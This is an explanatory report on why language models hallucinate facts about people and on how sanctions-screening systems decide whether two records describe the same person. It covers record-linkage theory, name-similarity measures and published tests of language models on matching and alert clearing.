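For all four kinds of entity, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name component, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name one. The base model already had this signal, so post-training seems to have only linked it to declining to answer.

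The researchers then changed the signal. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline to answer about a famous player. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but strengthening the known-name component made it invent an answer. The unknown-name component appears to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the model use the name when they retrieve facts. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

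However, recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that tests the same Gemma model beyond English, describes a similar mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines to answer by default, but components that respond to known names suppress this default. The model can therefore invent an answer when it recognises the name but doesn't know the fact. For example, when a user asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

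The forum post also suggests that the signal tracks familiarity rather than truth. In Arabic, the Gemma model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the familiarity signal affected this false claim in the same way as a true one.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal of uncertainty that appears just before the model answers. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the signal showed more uncertainty for the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This figure doesn't cover people, because the test left out the questions about the basketball players, nearly all of which the model declined to answer. Asking the model whether it was sure it knew a name was not a good substitute, because it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

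Further training can make a model less accurate about people it has already learned about. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, created fictional people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small model some of these biographies and then trained it to answer questions. When all the training questions of one type, such as field of study, were about people new to the model, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people it had already learned about. It also became less accurate about real people and things. The model was paying less attention to the person's name and more to the wording around it. Mixing in a few facts it had already learned near the end of training largely repaired the damage. A bank that trains a model on its own customer files should therefore check whether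 answers about other people get worse.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how often models decline to answer questions about names on which they have no information. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some questions asked whether the named thing existed, while others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the responses and counted any that did not decline to answer as a hallucination.

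Across six small and medium-sized open models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question was whether something existed and 33.4% when it was what the name meant. Models differed enormously. Llama 3.1 8B had an overall rate of 7.3%, and Gemma 3 12B had 73.3%. The results for invented events, works and places include some larger or more capable models:

| Share of questions answered as if the thing existed | Does it exist? | When? | Where? |
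|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 5% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS 20B almost always recognised an invented name when asked whether it existed, but supplied a location for four out of five when asked for one. With such a model, an analyst is much more likely to get a false answer by asking when Velichkin left the ministry than by asking whether he ever worked at one. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, so rewording a question this way won't help with every model.

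Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. Within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate generally fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then rose at 32 billion. Some of the low rates also reflect general caution, since the models that most often declined to answer questions about invented names also tended to decline more often about common real ones.

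PhantomBench contains no invented people, because Jung and Gonen removed personal names from their source, so its relevance to customers is indirect. How often models declined to answer about invented names correlated strongly with how often they declined on rare real names (0.755), and much less with how often they declined on common ones (0.322). A model may respond to a person absent from its training data much as it does to an invented festival. The 21 models tested do not include the most recent ones, and Jung and Gonen observe that web search often helps current assistants to decline.

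### Facts that a model has but does not use

Lack of knowledge cannot explain every error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Scientist QA, built from pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each of its 2,925 questions gives two names, a description that roughly fits both people, and a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose the other. In the paper's example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" must be Enrico Fermi and not Albert Einstein, but a model may still choose Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

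When models had only the scientists' names and no search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Random guessing would give 50%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

The researchers also asked two separate questions about the facts needed to make each choice. On a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. More reasoning reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but reduced GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%.

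Hu and colleagues found that models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous candidate, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2, on its high setting, chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise, and all the other model settings showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that specific associations, such as between a person and an award or institution, lead models to the wrong name. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers could not inspect the training data to confirm it. Gemini's low error rate is hard to compare with the others because Gemini also helped to write the questions.

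A reviewer closing a sanctions alert relies on the same kind of decisive fact, which in Velichkin's case was a birth date about 25 years away from the one on the list. A model working from memory might know both dates and still match the men because it associates "Velitchkin" so strongly with "arms broker". The error would also be hard to detect from the model's internal activity. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, methods that read this activity ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 57% to 66% of the time. A method that compared the answers with both full profiles did so 99% of the time.

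### Two people with one name

Each of these explanations fits different errors from the previous section. The once-seen bound fits GPT-4's error about Monperrus's birth year, which follows no pattern and appears in few texts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not explain invented citations, because publications usually appear in many places. They suggest that the model may store such facts poorly, which could also explain some wrong honours and supervisors. Questions with false premises resemble the PhantomBench questions that assumed something existed. Describing a witness as a defendant looks more like the errors in Scientist QA, if the model associates people named in court reports with the accused, but nobody has tested that directly.

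The bound does not cover conflation, because it applies to questions with one right answer. "When was Anton Velichkin born?" has two if two men share the name. Suppose the training text contains fifty reports about the man arrested in 2019 and one page about the dental technician, all of them true and all using the name Anton Velichkin. A model that imitated this text perfectly would describe the arrested man about fifty times out of fifty-one. Its answer would be true of someone with that name, so it would not count as an error under the theory, but it would be false about the bank's customer. Repetition in the training text normally makes a model less likely to invent facts, but here it makes the mistake more likely.

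A model can also mix up facts about the two men. The simple models that Miao and Kearns trained built each film record one item at a time, using pairs of items that had appeared together in training. A record could therefore match no real film even if every pair in it was true of some film. A shared name could similarly link "Anton Velichkin, dental technician" to "Anton Velichkin, arrested over hospital contracts". This is only an analogy, since modern models use much more context.

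The familiarity signal may increase the risk of false claims about obscure customers who share a name with a well-known politician. If the signal responds to the name, such a customer will look familiar, and the model will be less likely to decline to answer. The model would then give the least warning about the customers most at risk from a false answer. The studies here did not test this, but it follows from how the signal appears to work.

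Supplying documents doesn't fully solve the problem either. It worked in Scientist QA because each profile belonged to a known scientist with a distinct name. A bank that holds two records for "Anton Velichkin" must first decide whether they describe the same man.

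## How can anyone tell whether two records describe the same person?

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same real person or organisation. Statisticians worked on it long before banks did, because birth, marriage and health records often lack a common identity number. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues published a computer method for linking 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records, using names, initials, birthplaces and some ages, none of which was fully reliable. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reports that the program found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

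Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's statistical office, then gave the method a mathematical basis in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their model, which is still widely used, shows how much each piece of evidence helps to establish identity, and that a name alone helps little.

### How much each field counts

For each field, the model needs the probability that two records agree if they describe the same person (m) and the probability that they agree if they describe different people (u). Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's matching software, calls m largely a measure of data quality and u a measure of coincidence. For example, birth dates might agree in 98% of true pairs and differ in the rest because of typing errors. Sex agrees in about half of all random pairs, so a match on sex is only weak evidence that two records describe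 the same person.

The ratio m/u measures how much more often a field agrees for one person than for two. Fellegi and Sunter use its logarithm as a weight, so that the weights of all the fields can simply be added up:

- If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u).
- If it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.
- If it is missing from either record, its weight is 0.

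With logarithms to base 2, each additional point doubles the odds of a match. A rare name has a small u and therefore a large weight. The rule links pairs whose total is above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and leaves those in between for a person to examine.

### A name and a birth date

Suppose the chance that a given customer is a particular listed person is 1 in 1,000,000 before anyone compares their details. One person in 10,000 has the listed name, so u is 1/10,000. Let m be 0.95, which allows for true matches with a different spelling. If the names agree, the ratio m/u is 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.0095, or a probability of about 0.9%.

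This is the base-rate effect that makes most alerts false: among a million customers, about 100 would share the listed man's name.

If the full birth dates also agree, with m = 0.97 and u = 1/20,000 (since 55 years contain about 20,000 dates), the ratio is 19,400. This raises the odds to about 184 to 1 and the probability to 99.5%. In weights, −19.9 for the prior, 13.2 for the name and 14.2 for the birth date add up to 7.5.

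The table repeats the calculation for a rare name and for other birth-date evidence:

| Birth-date evidence | 1 person in 10,000 has the name | 1 person in 1,000,000 has the name |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.9% | 49% |
| Only the year is known, and it agrees | 34% | 98% |
| Full date agrees | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| Full date differs | 0.03% | 2.8% |

(For the year alone, m is again 0.97 and u is 1/55.)

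Even a one-in-a-million name doesn't settle whether two records describe the same person if there is no birth date. With a name that rare, a conflicting date doesn't quite settle it either, because a 2.8% chance of clearing a sanctioned person is far too high. A reviewer would want to know whether the dates differ by one digit, which could be a typing error, or by 25 years, as in Velichkin's case. The model can weight small and large differences separately, but this simple version does not.

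OFAC gives similar advice without the numbers. It tells firms to go on to the next step if several details match, such as name and date of birth. It also warns that an address alone may not be enough because several businesses can share one.

The 99.5% also depends heavily on the prior, which was set as if the listed man were certain to be one of the million customers. If there is only one chance in a thousand that he banks there, the prior falls to one in a billion, and the same agreement on the common name and full birth date gives a probability of only 16%.

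American voting records show this effect on a large scale. ProPublica's *Double voting is extremely rare and one solution might be worse* reports that researchers found more than 2.8 million pairs of 2012 voting records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They estimated that only about 30,000 pairs, or about 1%, were one person recorded as voting twice. A national file contains so many possible pairs that even rare coincidences occur many times. Some names are also very common. Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations* counts 12,553 registered voters named Maria Rodriguez, only the 17th most common name in its data.

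### What "optimal" means here

Fellegi and Sunter proved that, among all rules that use the same comparisons and stay within two error limits set by the user, their two-threshold rule sends the fewest pairs to human review. The limits are the maximum rates of linking records of different people and of rejecting records of the same person.

The proof ranks every possible pattern of agreement by its ratio m/u. Patterns at the top yield the most true matches for each false one, so it is best to link pairs from the top down until the allowance for false links is used up. For the same reason, it is best to reject pairs from the bottom up until the allowance for missed matches is used up. Reviewers get the pairs left in the middle, which are as few as the two allowances permit.

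This guarantee assumes that the user knows m and u and has already chosen which fields to compare. The rule considers each pair separately, so it can link one customer to two different listed people. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) notes that the original model often produces several links to the same record.

The limit on false links applies to the share of *non-matching pairs* that the rule links, not the share of *links* that are wrong. Because so few customers are listed, most links can be wrong even when the limit is low. Fellegi and Sunter note that their theorem does not depend on the prior, so a bank that wants to know how far to trust a link has to add the prior, as in the example above.

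The user must also choose the acceptable error rates when applying the theorem. *Analysis of Linked Files* describes the choice of thresholds as subjective in practice, since people base it on manual review or on results at different settings. A bank could instead set the thresholds according to how serious each type of error is, as a later section explains.

### Which records to compare, and how

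Newcombe's files contained about 3.9 billion possible pairs, far too many for a 1950s computer to compare. He therefore used blocking, which means choosing which pairs to compare. His program compared two records only if their surnames had the same Soundex code, a letter and three digits that represent roughly how a name sounds. For example, "Ayad" and "Ayot" both become A300.

Blocking can also separate records that describe the same person. Soundex turns "Velichkin" into V425 and "Velitchkin" into V432 because of the extra *t*, so a system that relied on Soundex would never compare the two. Fellegi and Sunter count every pair outside a block as rejected, which reduces false links but increases missed matches. The bank gets no alert for a missed match, so these errors are especially hard to notice, and neither a reviewer nor a language model that reads alerts can correct them.

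Modern screening systems usually search more broadly. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a search index that gathers a broad set of candidates, which a separate program then scores. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenSanctions builds the index for its own database from identity numbers and short runs of letters in names. "Velichkin" and "Velitchkin" share five three-letter runs (*vel*, *eli*, *chk*, *hki* and *kin*), so such an index could pair them as candidates.

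Once a system has a pair, it needs to measure how alike the names are. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Jaro-Winkler similarity runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra credit to names that begin the same way. It starts from the Jaro score:

J = (c/a + c/b + (c − t)/c) ÷ 3

Here a and b are the lengths of the names, c is the number of characters they share at roughly the same position, and t is half the number of shared characters that are out of order. The final score is J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J), where p is the number of identical letters at the start, up to four.

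For "Velichkin" and "Velitchkin", all nine letters of the shorter name appear in order in the longer one, so J = (9/9 + 9/10 + 9/9) ÷ 3 = 0.967. The shared beginning, "Veli", raises the score to 0.98.

| Names | Edit distance | Jaro-Winkler | Same Soundex code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velichkin, Velitchkin | 1 | 0.98 | no |
| Marin, Martin | 1 | 0.96 | no |
| Ayad, Ayot | 2 | 0.73 | yes |

None of these methods reliably distinguishes a spelling variant from a different name. "Velitchkin" is another way to transliterate "Velichkin", while Marin and Martin are different surnames, yet both pairs have an edit distance of 1 and similar Jaro-Winkler scores. Systems combine several methods. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, an archived help page from 2020, describes a score based on both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex.

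A similarity score is also not the probability of a match, because it depends on how the names are spelled and not on how many people have them. Two records with the name Maria Rodriguez get a perfect name score, and so do two records with a name that only one person in the world has. The second pair is more likely to describe the same person because u is lower for rarer names.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

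Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, both among records of the same person and among records of different people, but first names and surnames are often related. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of "Mohammed Khan", which is relatively common as a full name in its data although neither part occurs often. Suppose one person in 200 has a certain first name and one in 500 has a certain surname. Multiplying these rates gives one person in 100,000 with both names. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the calculation overstates the evidence tenfold.

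Relatives cause a similar problem because they can share a surname, an address and sometimes many other details. Binette and Steorts describe two records of deaths in El Salvador's civil war, for "Julian Andres Ramos Rojas" and "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and municipality. The records could describe one victim whose name was badly scanned, or a father and son. Two relatives who died together would match on both date and place, so those matches are not separate evidence that the records describe one person.

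Fellegi and Sunter thought their method would tolerate some dependence between fields if the files contained enough identifying information. Later research described by Binette and Steorts supports this, finding that accounting for dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart but made little difference when they were good at it. Sanctions screening is often in the first situation because its records are sparse.

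Birth dates can also mislead because people sometimes enter 1 January when they know only the year, as Splink's guide mentions. Suppose one person in ten in a group has 1 January as their recorded birthday. The chance that a random member's record shows 1 January 1961 is about 1 in 550 instead of 1 in 20,000, so agreement on that date raises the probability of a match in the common-name example to about 84% instead of 99.5%.

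Aliases help a bank find a listed person who uses another name, but each one also makes a false match with a stranger more likely. If an entry lists ten names, each shared by one person in 10,000, about one stranger in 1,000 will match at least one. In the example, agreement on a name and the full birth date would then give a 95% probability that the two records describe the same person.

OFAC marks broad or generic aliases as weak. The examples in its *Weak Aliases* include "Ahmed the Tall" and "Ahmed the Sudanese". OFAC generally doesn't expect firms to search for weak aliases, but expects that they may help firms check a match found through other information. This makes sense under the model, because a weak alias carries a small positive weight that can support other evidence but is too small to justify a search on its own.

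Transliteration can give one person's name several spellings in the Latin alphabet, which lowers m, and can give the same spelling to names that differ in the original script, which raises u. A rare spelling can also make a common name look rare. Splink has a similar problem with "Siohban", a misspelling of "Siobhan", and lets users cap the extra weight for rare values.

Comparing names in different writing systems is harder still. OpenSanctions warns that its fuzzy matching has higher error rates across scripts, including Arabic and Chinese. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, 3.83% of pairs combine a Latin-script name with a name in another script. Smith and colleagues found that language models also sometimes reject true matches because the transliterations differ.

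Finally, the list itself can be wrong. In January 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Alessandro Bazzoni, whom it accused of links to a network evading sanctions on Venezuelan oil, and companies it tied to him. One of those companies belonged to a different Alessandro Bazzoni, who ran a restaurant in Verona, as the BBC reported in *Italian restaurant owner wrongly targeted by US sanctions*. Another belonged to a third Alessandro Bazzoni, who made advertising for small businesses, according to The Maritime Executive's *Aiming at Venezuela, U.S. Accidentally Sanctions Small Business Owners*. The Treasury removed both companies from the list on 31 March. Until then, a bank that compared the restaurant's details with the list would have correctly matched them to an entry the Treasury had added by mistake.

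### Two men named Khalid Mehmood

Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men named Khalid Mehmood. Their records give different national identity numbers, different fathers' names, and addresses in Lahore and Attock respectively. Smith and colleagues report that OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher still gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. The matcher combined 18 features, including the similarity of names, dates and identity numbers, so its inputs included evidence that the men were different.

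The two records have the same name, country and list, but different identity numbers and fathers' names. The name is common, and the country adds almost nothing once both men are on a Pakistani list. The identity number matters much more, because one person should have only one. If identity numbers agree in 99% of pairs of records for the same person, a disagreement divides the odds of a match by about 100. If fathers' names agree in 90% of such pairs, a disagreement divides the odds by roughly another ten. Even if the name and country had justified a 98% probability that the records describe the same man, these two differences would reduce it to about 5%, assuming that errors in the two fields are independent.

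OpenSanctions has since deprecated this matcher. The one it now recommends, in place since December 2025, lowers the score when details such as country, birth date or address conflict.

A matching method can also rely too much on conflicts between records. Smith and colleagues prompted language models to look for contradictions and added, "The DEFAULT is POSITIVE unless you find proof of difference." They correctly told the models that a missing field is not evidence of difference, but it isn't evidence of a match either. Under the Fellegi-Sunter model, it leaves the odds unchanged.

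A default of "same person" was reasonable for the test data, in which 76.9% of the pairs were true matches, but it would be dangerous for ordinary alerts. At the invented bank from the first section, only about one alert in a thousand was correct, so the starting odds of a match were more than 3,000 times lower. A model that followed this prompt would conclude that the applicant, a dental technician, was the man arrested, because nothing in the report of Anton Velichkin's arrest contradicts the applicant's records.

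### What a written profile adds

Suppose a model is given only the customer's name and writes three detailed paragraphs about Anton Velichkin's career. The paragraphs may be convincing, but they add no evidence that the customer is the man described. The model would have written the same text if the customer were only a namesake, so the text is equally likely either way, which makes the ratio m/u 1 and the weight 0.

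Prose can help identify someone if it contains facts from an independent source that a reviewer can compare with the customer's records. In an OpenSanctions example, two records for a Chinese politician agreed on his name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity. The model assigned to challenge proposed matches flagged this one as doubtful because one record listed him as a National People's Congress delegate for Ningxia and the other for Gansu, and each delegate represents only one province. The province names were the useful evidence, and they would have been just as useful in a table.

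A fact that a model recalls from memory can be evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the same fact in a record. Suppose the model recalls a listed person's birth date correctly 60% of the time. If the customer is that person, the recalled date would agree with the customer's records about 0.6 × 0.97 = 58% of the time. A disagreement would reduce the odds of a match by a factor of only about 2.4, compared with 33 for a disagreement with the date on the list, so it would be a poor reason to clear anyone. Agreement would be much stronger evidence, unless the prompt included the customer's birth date, because the model might then have repeated it.

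A matching name is enough on its own only if the name is extremely rare. With the original prior of one in a million, a name match gives a 95% probability only if no more than about one person in 20 million has the name. A model that has only the name would also need a reliable estimate of that frequency. It can't infer this from how rarely it has encountered the name in print, because most people, whatever their name, never appear in print.

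## How accurate is list screening, with and without language models?

Conventional screening software finds most listed people when their names are spelled in a familiar way, but it also raises many false alerts. In published tests, language models removed most of those false alerts. But in the test closest to a bank's daily work, they also wrongly cleared about one listed person in fifty, all of whom a simple birth-date rule would have escalated. None of these tests used a bank's real customers, and some of the results would be very different at a bank, where true matches are much rarer.

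### Are more than 90% of alerts false?

Compliance writers often state that over 90% of screening alerts are false. The claim is plausible, but it has no known primary source for the screening of customers against sanctions lists. Biometric Update, a trade publication, calls a 95% false-positive rate the industry's "dirty secret benchmark". Youverify, a compliance software vendor, attributes a range of 90–95% to the accounting firm PwC, but that range is for transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns in payments, not names on a list. *The 95% Problem*, a paper by the vendor BlueVerge, gives 90–99%. These figures don't all measure the same thing, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm one another.

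The best official figures come from the European Commission (2022), which reported that payment providers rejected 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euro because of inefficient sanctions screening, and that 99.8% of these rejections were wrong. Out of 100,000 such payments, providers would have rejected 9,400, about 19 of them correctly. Instant payments have to go through within seconds, so nobody had time to review the alerts and the software's mistakes became final. The error rate may well differ when banks screen customers, because a bank usually knows its customer's birth date but often knows little more than a name for the other party to a payment.

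True matches are better documented than false alerts. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026) describes a check of about 15 million customer records, from every bank the Central Bank licenses, against a national list of 290 people and organisations. The check produced 15 matches, and the authorities ruled two false, which leaves about one true match per 1.2 million records. A similar check against the UN list, which had 1,000 entries, produced three confirmed matches and two partial ones, all organisations.

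Seven of the 15 matches with the national list were people. Three agreed on name, nationality and birth date, and all three were correct. The other four, which included the two false matches, agreed only on name and nationality. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they fit the calculation in the previous section, where a name without a birth date was weak evidence of identity.

The central bank's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that the banks' screening was working effectively. It searched by edit distance and required names to be at least 90% similar for the national list and 95% for the UN list. "Anton Velichkin" and "Anton Velitchkin" are 94% similar on the usual version of this measure, so the UN search would have missed the pair. A search this strict can show that banks found the obvious matches, but not how many listed people have accounts under another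 spelling.

American and British figures also suggest that true matches are very rare. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks, reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, for screening of wire transfers and accounts. This appears to be a share of everything the banks screened, so we can't tell from it how many alerts were false. Some of the banks had no true customer matches.

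Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collects screening data from the firms it supervises. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the firms that reported regular screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022. These firms can't tell from their own records how many listed people they miss, so almost all the evidence on missed matches comes from tests with prepared cases.

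### Regulators' tests of screening software

The FCA ran such tests on firms' systems. When names matched the sanctions list exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right person or organisation. When names had small changes, such as minor spelling variations, 75% did. The FCA describes both figures as shares of the alerts. They don't measure the share of listed names that the systems found, because a system that raised no alert for half of the names could still score 90%.

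AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells such tests, reports that regulators in Gibraltar and the UAE also found weaker results on altered names.

Some of the failures the FCA describes are simple. Titles and honorifics lowered similarity scores below the alert threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default, and some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without producing an alert. One retail bank processed payments for a newly sanctioned person because its phonetic and spelling rules did not recognise legitimate variants of the name.

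The FCA also found that people wrongly close alerts. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped mandatory escalation and missed a link to a ship's sanctioned owner. The FCA gives no error rate for human reviewers, but a bank would most need that figure to judge whether a language model is an improvement.

### Company names and addresses

The Federal Reserve staff study by Allen and Hatfield compared language models with fuzzy matching on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. The researchers paired each name or address with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match and a near miss that should not, which made 2,756 comparisons for each method. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the near miss was "Haven Banking Co." GPT-4o wrote the variants and near misses, and the researchers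 checked them in small batches. Eight other models then rated each pair from 0 to 100.

The strongest conventional method was the weighted ratio, which runs several fuzzy comparisons and keeps the highest score. The researchers standardised common abbreviations before using it. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger language models produced 92% fewer false matches than this method and found 11% more true matches. Four smaller models from the same developers produced 80% fewer false matches and also found 11% more true matches.

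How many more true matches the language models found depended heavily on the method they were compared with. They found 40% more than the average of four ordinary fuzzy methods on unprepared text. Standardising abbreviations reduced this advantage to about 17%, and switching to the weighted ratio reduced it to 11%. Much of the original advantage therefore came from knowing, for example, that "Ltd" means "Limited", which a bank can build into ordinary software. The reduction in false matches hardly changed, at 91% on unprepared text and 92% against the weighted ratio.

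Fuzzy methods gave similar scores to the variants and the near misses, so no threshold could separate them well. The language models mostly scored the near misses close to 0 and the variants close to 100. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less, but a bank also has few middle scores it can use to choose which pairs a person should check.

The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tested a cascade, in which a language model sees only the pairs that cheaper methods cannot settle:

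1. If the two texts are identical, the system declares a match.
2. Otherwise it computes the weighted ratio. A score below 45 means no match, and a score above 98 means a match.
3. A language model rates everything in between.

"Anton Velichkin" and "Anton Velitchkin" would score about 97 and go to the language model. The cascade reduced the average time for the larger models from 180 seconds to 99, and using only the fastest of them reduced it to 49. Accuracy barely changed. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 using results on the same kind of pairs, so a bank would have to set its own. A bank would probably save more time in practice, because comparing each payment with a whole list produces a far higher proportion of unrelated pairs.

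None of this shows how well the models handle people's names. Allen and Hatfield excluded personal names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, and they considered transliteration beyond the scope of the study. They also took their examples from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet. The study therefore leaves out much of what makes screening customers difficult.

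The models also received only two pieces of text, with no birth dates or other details. If two men are both called Anton Velichkin, the cascade would match them at the first step. The 92% reduction applies to organisations and addresses that look alike but differ in their wording, not to namesakes, who cause many of the false alerts about people.

### Records from real lists

OpenSanctions Pairs, which Smith and colleagues released, includes people, and its records have birth dates, identity numbers and other details where the sources supply them. The data set contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, each with a label for whether the two records describe the same person or thing. The labels come from OpenSanctions' analysts or follow automatically from their decisions.

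Smith and colleagues measured precision, the share of declared matches that are true, and recall, the share of true matches that a method finds. OpenSanctions' older rule-based matcher had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 99.4%. GPT-4o had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 99.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 99.1% but a recall of 92.1%, so it rejected about one true match in thirteen. The language models sometimes wrongly treated small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart, as proof that two records described different people.

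These precision figures are higher than they would be at a bank, because 76.9% of the pairs are true matches. A program that labeled every pair a match would have 76.9% precision and 100% recall. The rule matcher's precision of 84.5% is only 7.6 points higher.

A more useful number is how often a method declares a match when the records describe *different* people or things. GPT-4o did so in 0.9% of all pairs. Only 23.1% of the pairs were non-matches, so its false-match rate among them was 0.9 ÷ 23.1, or about 3.9%. The same calculation gives 62% for the rule matcher. If these rates stayed the same at a bank, precision would follow from the base rate:

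precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of alerts that are true, r is recall and f is the false-match rate among non-matches. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 100 (1%) are true. GPT-4o would confirm 99 of the true alerts and about 386 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 99 of its roughly 485 matches would be right, a precision of about 20%. The rule matcher would also confirm 99 true alerts, but it would confirm about 6,100 false ones, a precision of under 2%.

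| | Precision in the test | Recall | False-match rate among non-matches | Precision if 1% of alerts are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring every pair a match | 76.9% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Rule matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 62% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 99.3% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 5.6% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 3.9% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 2.6% | 26% |

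(The last two columns are calculations from rounded figures, so they are approximate.)

A precision of 20% may still be very useful. GPT-4o would cut the alerts people have to read from 10,000 to 485 and miss one listed person. Claude Opus 4.5 would cut them to about 350 but miss eight. If only one alert in a thousand were true, as at the invented bank in the first section, GPT-4o's precision would fall to 2.5%. The bank would still need to check the model's declared matches before acting on them.

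The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule matcher, because OpenSanctions set its threshold low so that analysts would see almost every possible match. A higher threshold would have made the matcher more precise but lowered its recall. GPT-5.2 Pro's false-match rate is uncertain, because Smith and colleagues tested the model on only 800 pairs and the rate is based on about ten mistakes.

A third of the data set does not compare people or organisations. When analysts merge two records of a politician, for example, the database automatically merges the two records that link the politician to the same post. Such pairs are always true matches, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they raise every method's overall score. They make up about 44% of the true matches. If Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on them, it rejected about 14% of the other true matches, compared with 8% of all true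 matches. On the same assumption, GPT-4o rejected 1.6% of the other true matches, compared with 0.9% of all true matches.

The false-match rates may not apply to customers either, because they were measured with the prompt quoted in the previous section, which made "same person" the default answer. With sparse customer records, that default would produce many more false matches.

### A test of clearing alerts

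A bank reviewer has to apply the bank's policy to an alert and decide whether to clear or escalate it. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested language models on this task. Huyut works for a Turkish bank, and Turkish rules require banks to keep their main systems in the country, so the study used open models that a bank could run itself.

The experiment screened 12,200 invented customers against the people on the UK and EU sanctions lists who had a recorded birth date. Of these customers, 1,200 represented listed people. Some had the listed person's exact name or a listed alias, while others had reordered names, typing errors, or Turkish spellings of Arabic and Cyrillic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Half of the 1,200 had the listed birth date, and the rest had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month.

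The other 11,000 customers were not listed people. Some were namesakes born at least five years before or after every birth date on the list entry. Others had the listed person's birth date but a different, though similar-looking, surname. The rest were a general population with random birth dates.

Fuzzy matching raised the alerts, and three models then reviewed each one under a 291-word policy. The policy let them clear a customer only if the birth date conflicted with every date on the list entry or the name was truly different. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants did not count as differences, and a different nationality alone was not enough to clear a customer. For comparison, a simple date rule cleared customers whose birth dates conflicted with the list and escalated everyone else.

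The table shows the results after the correction of a data error described below:

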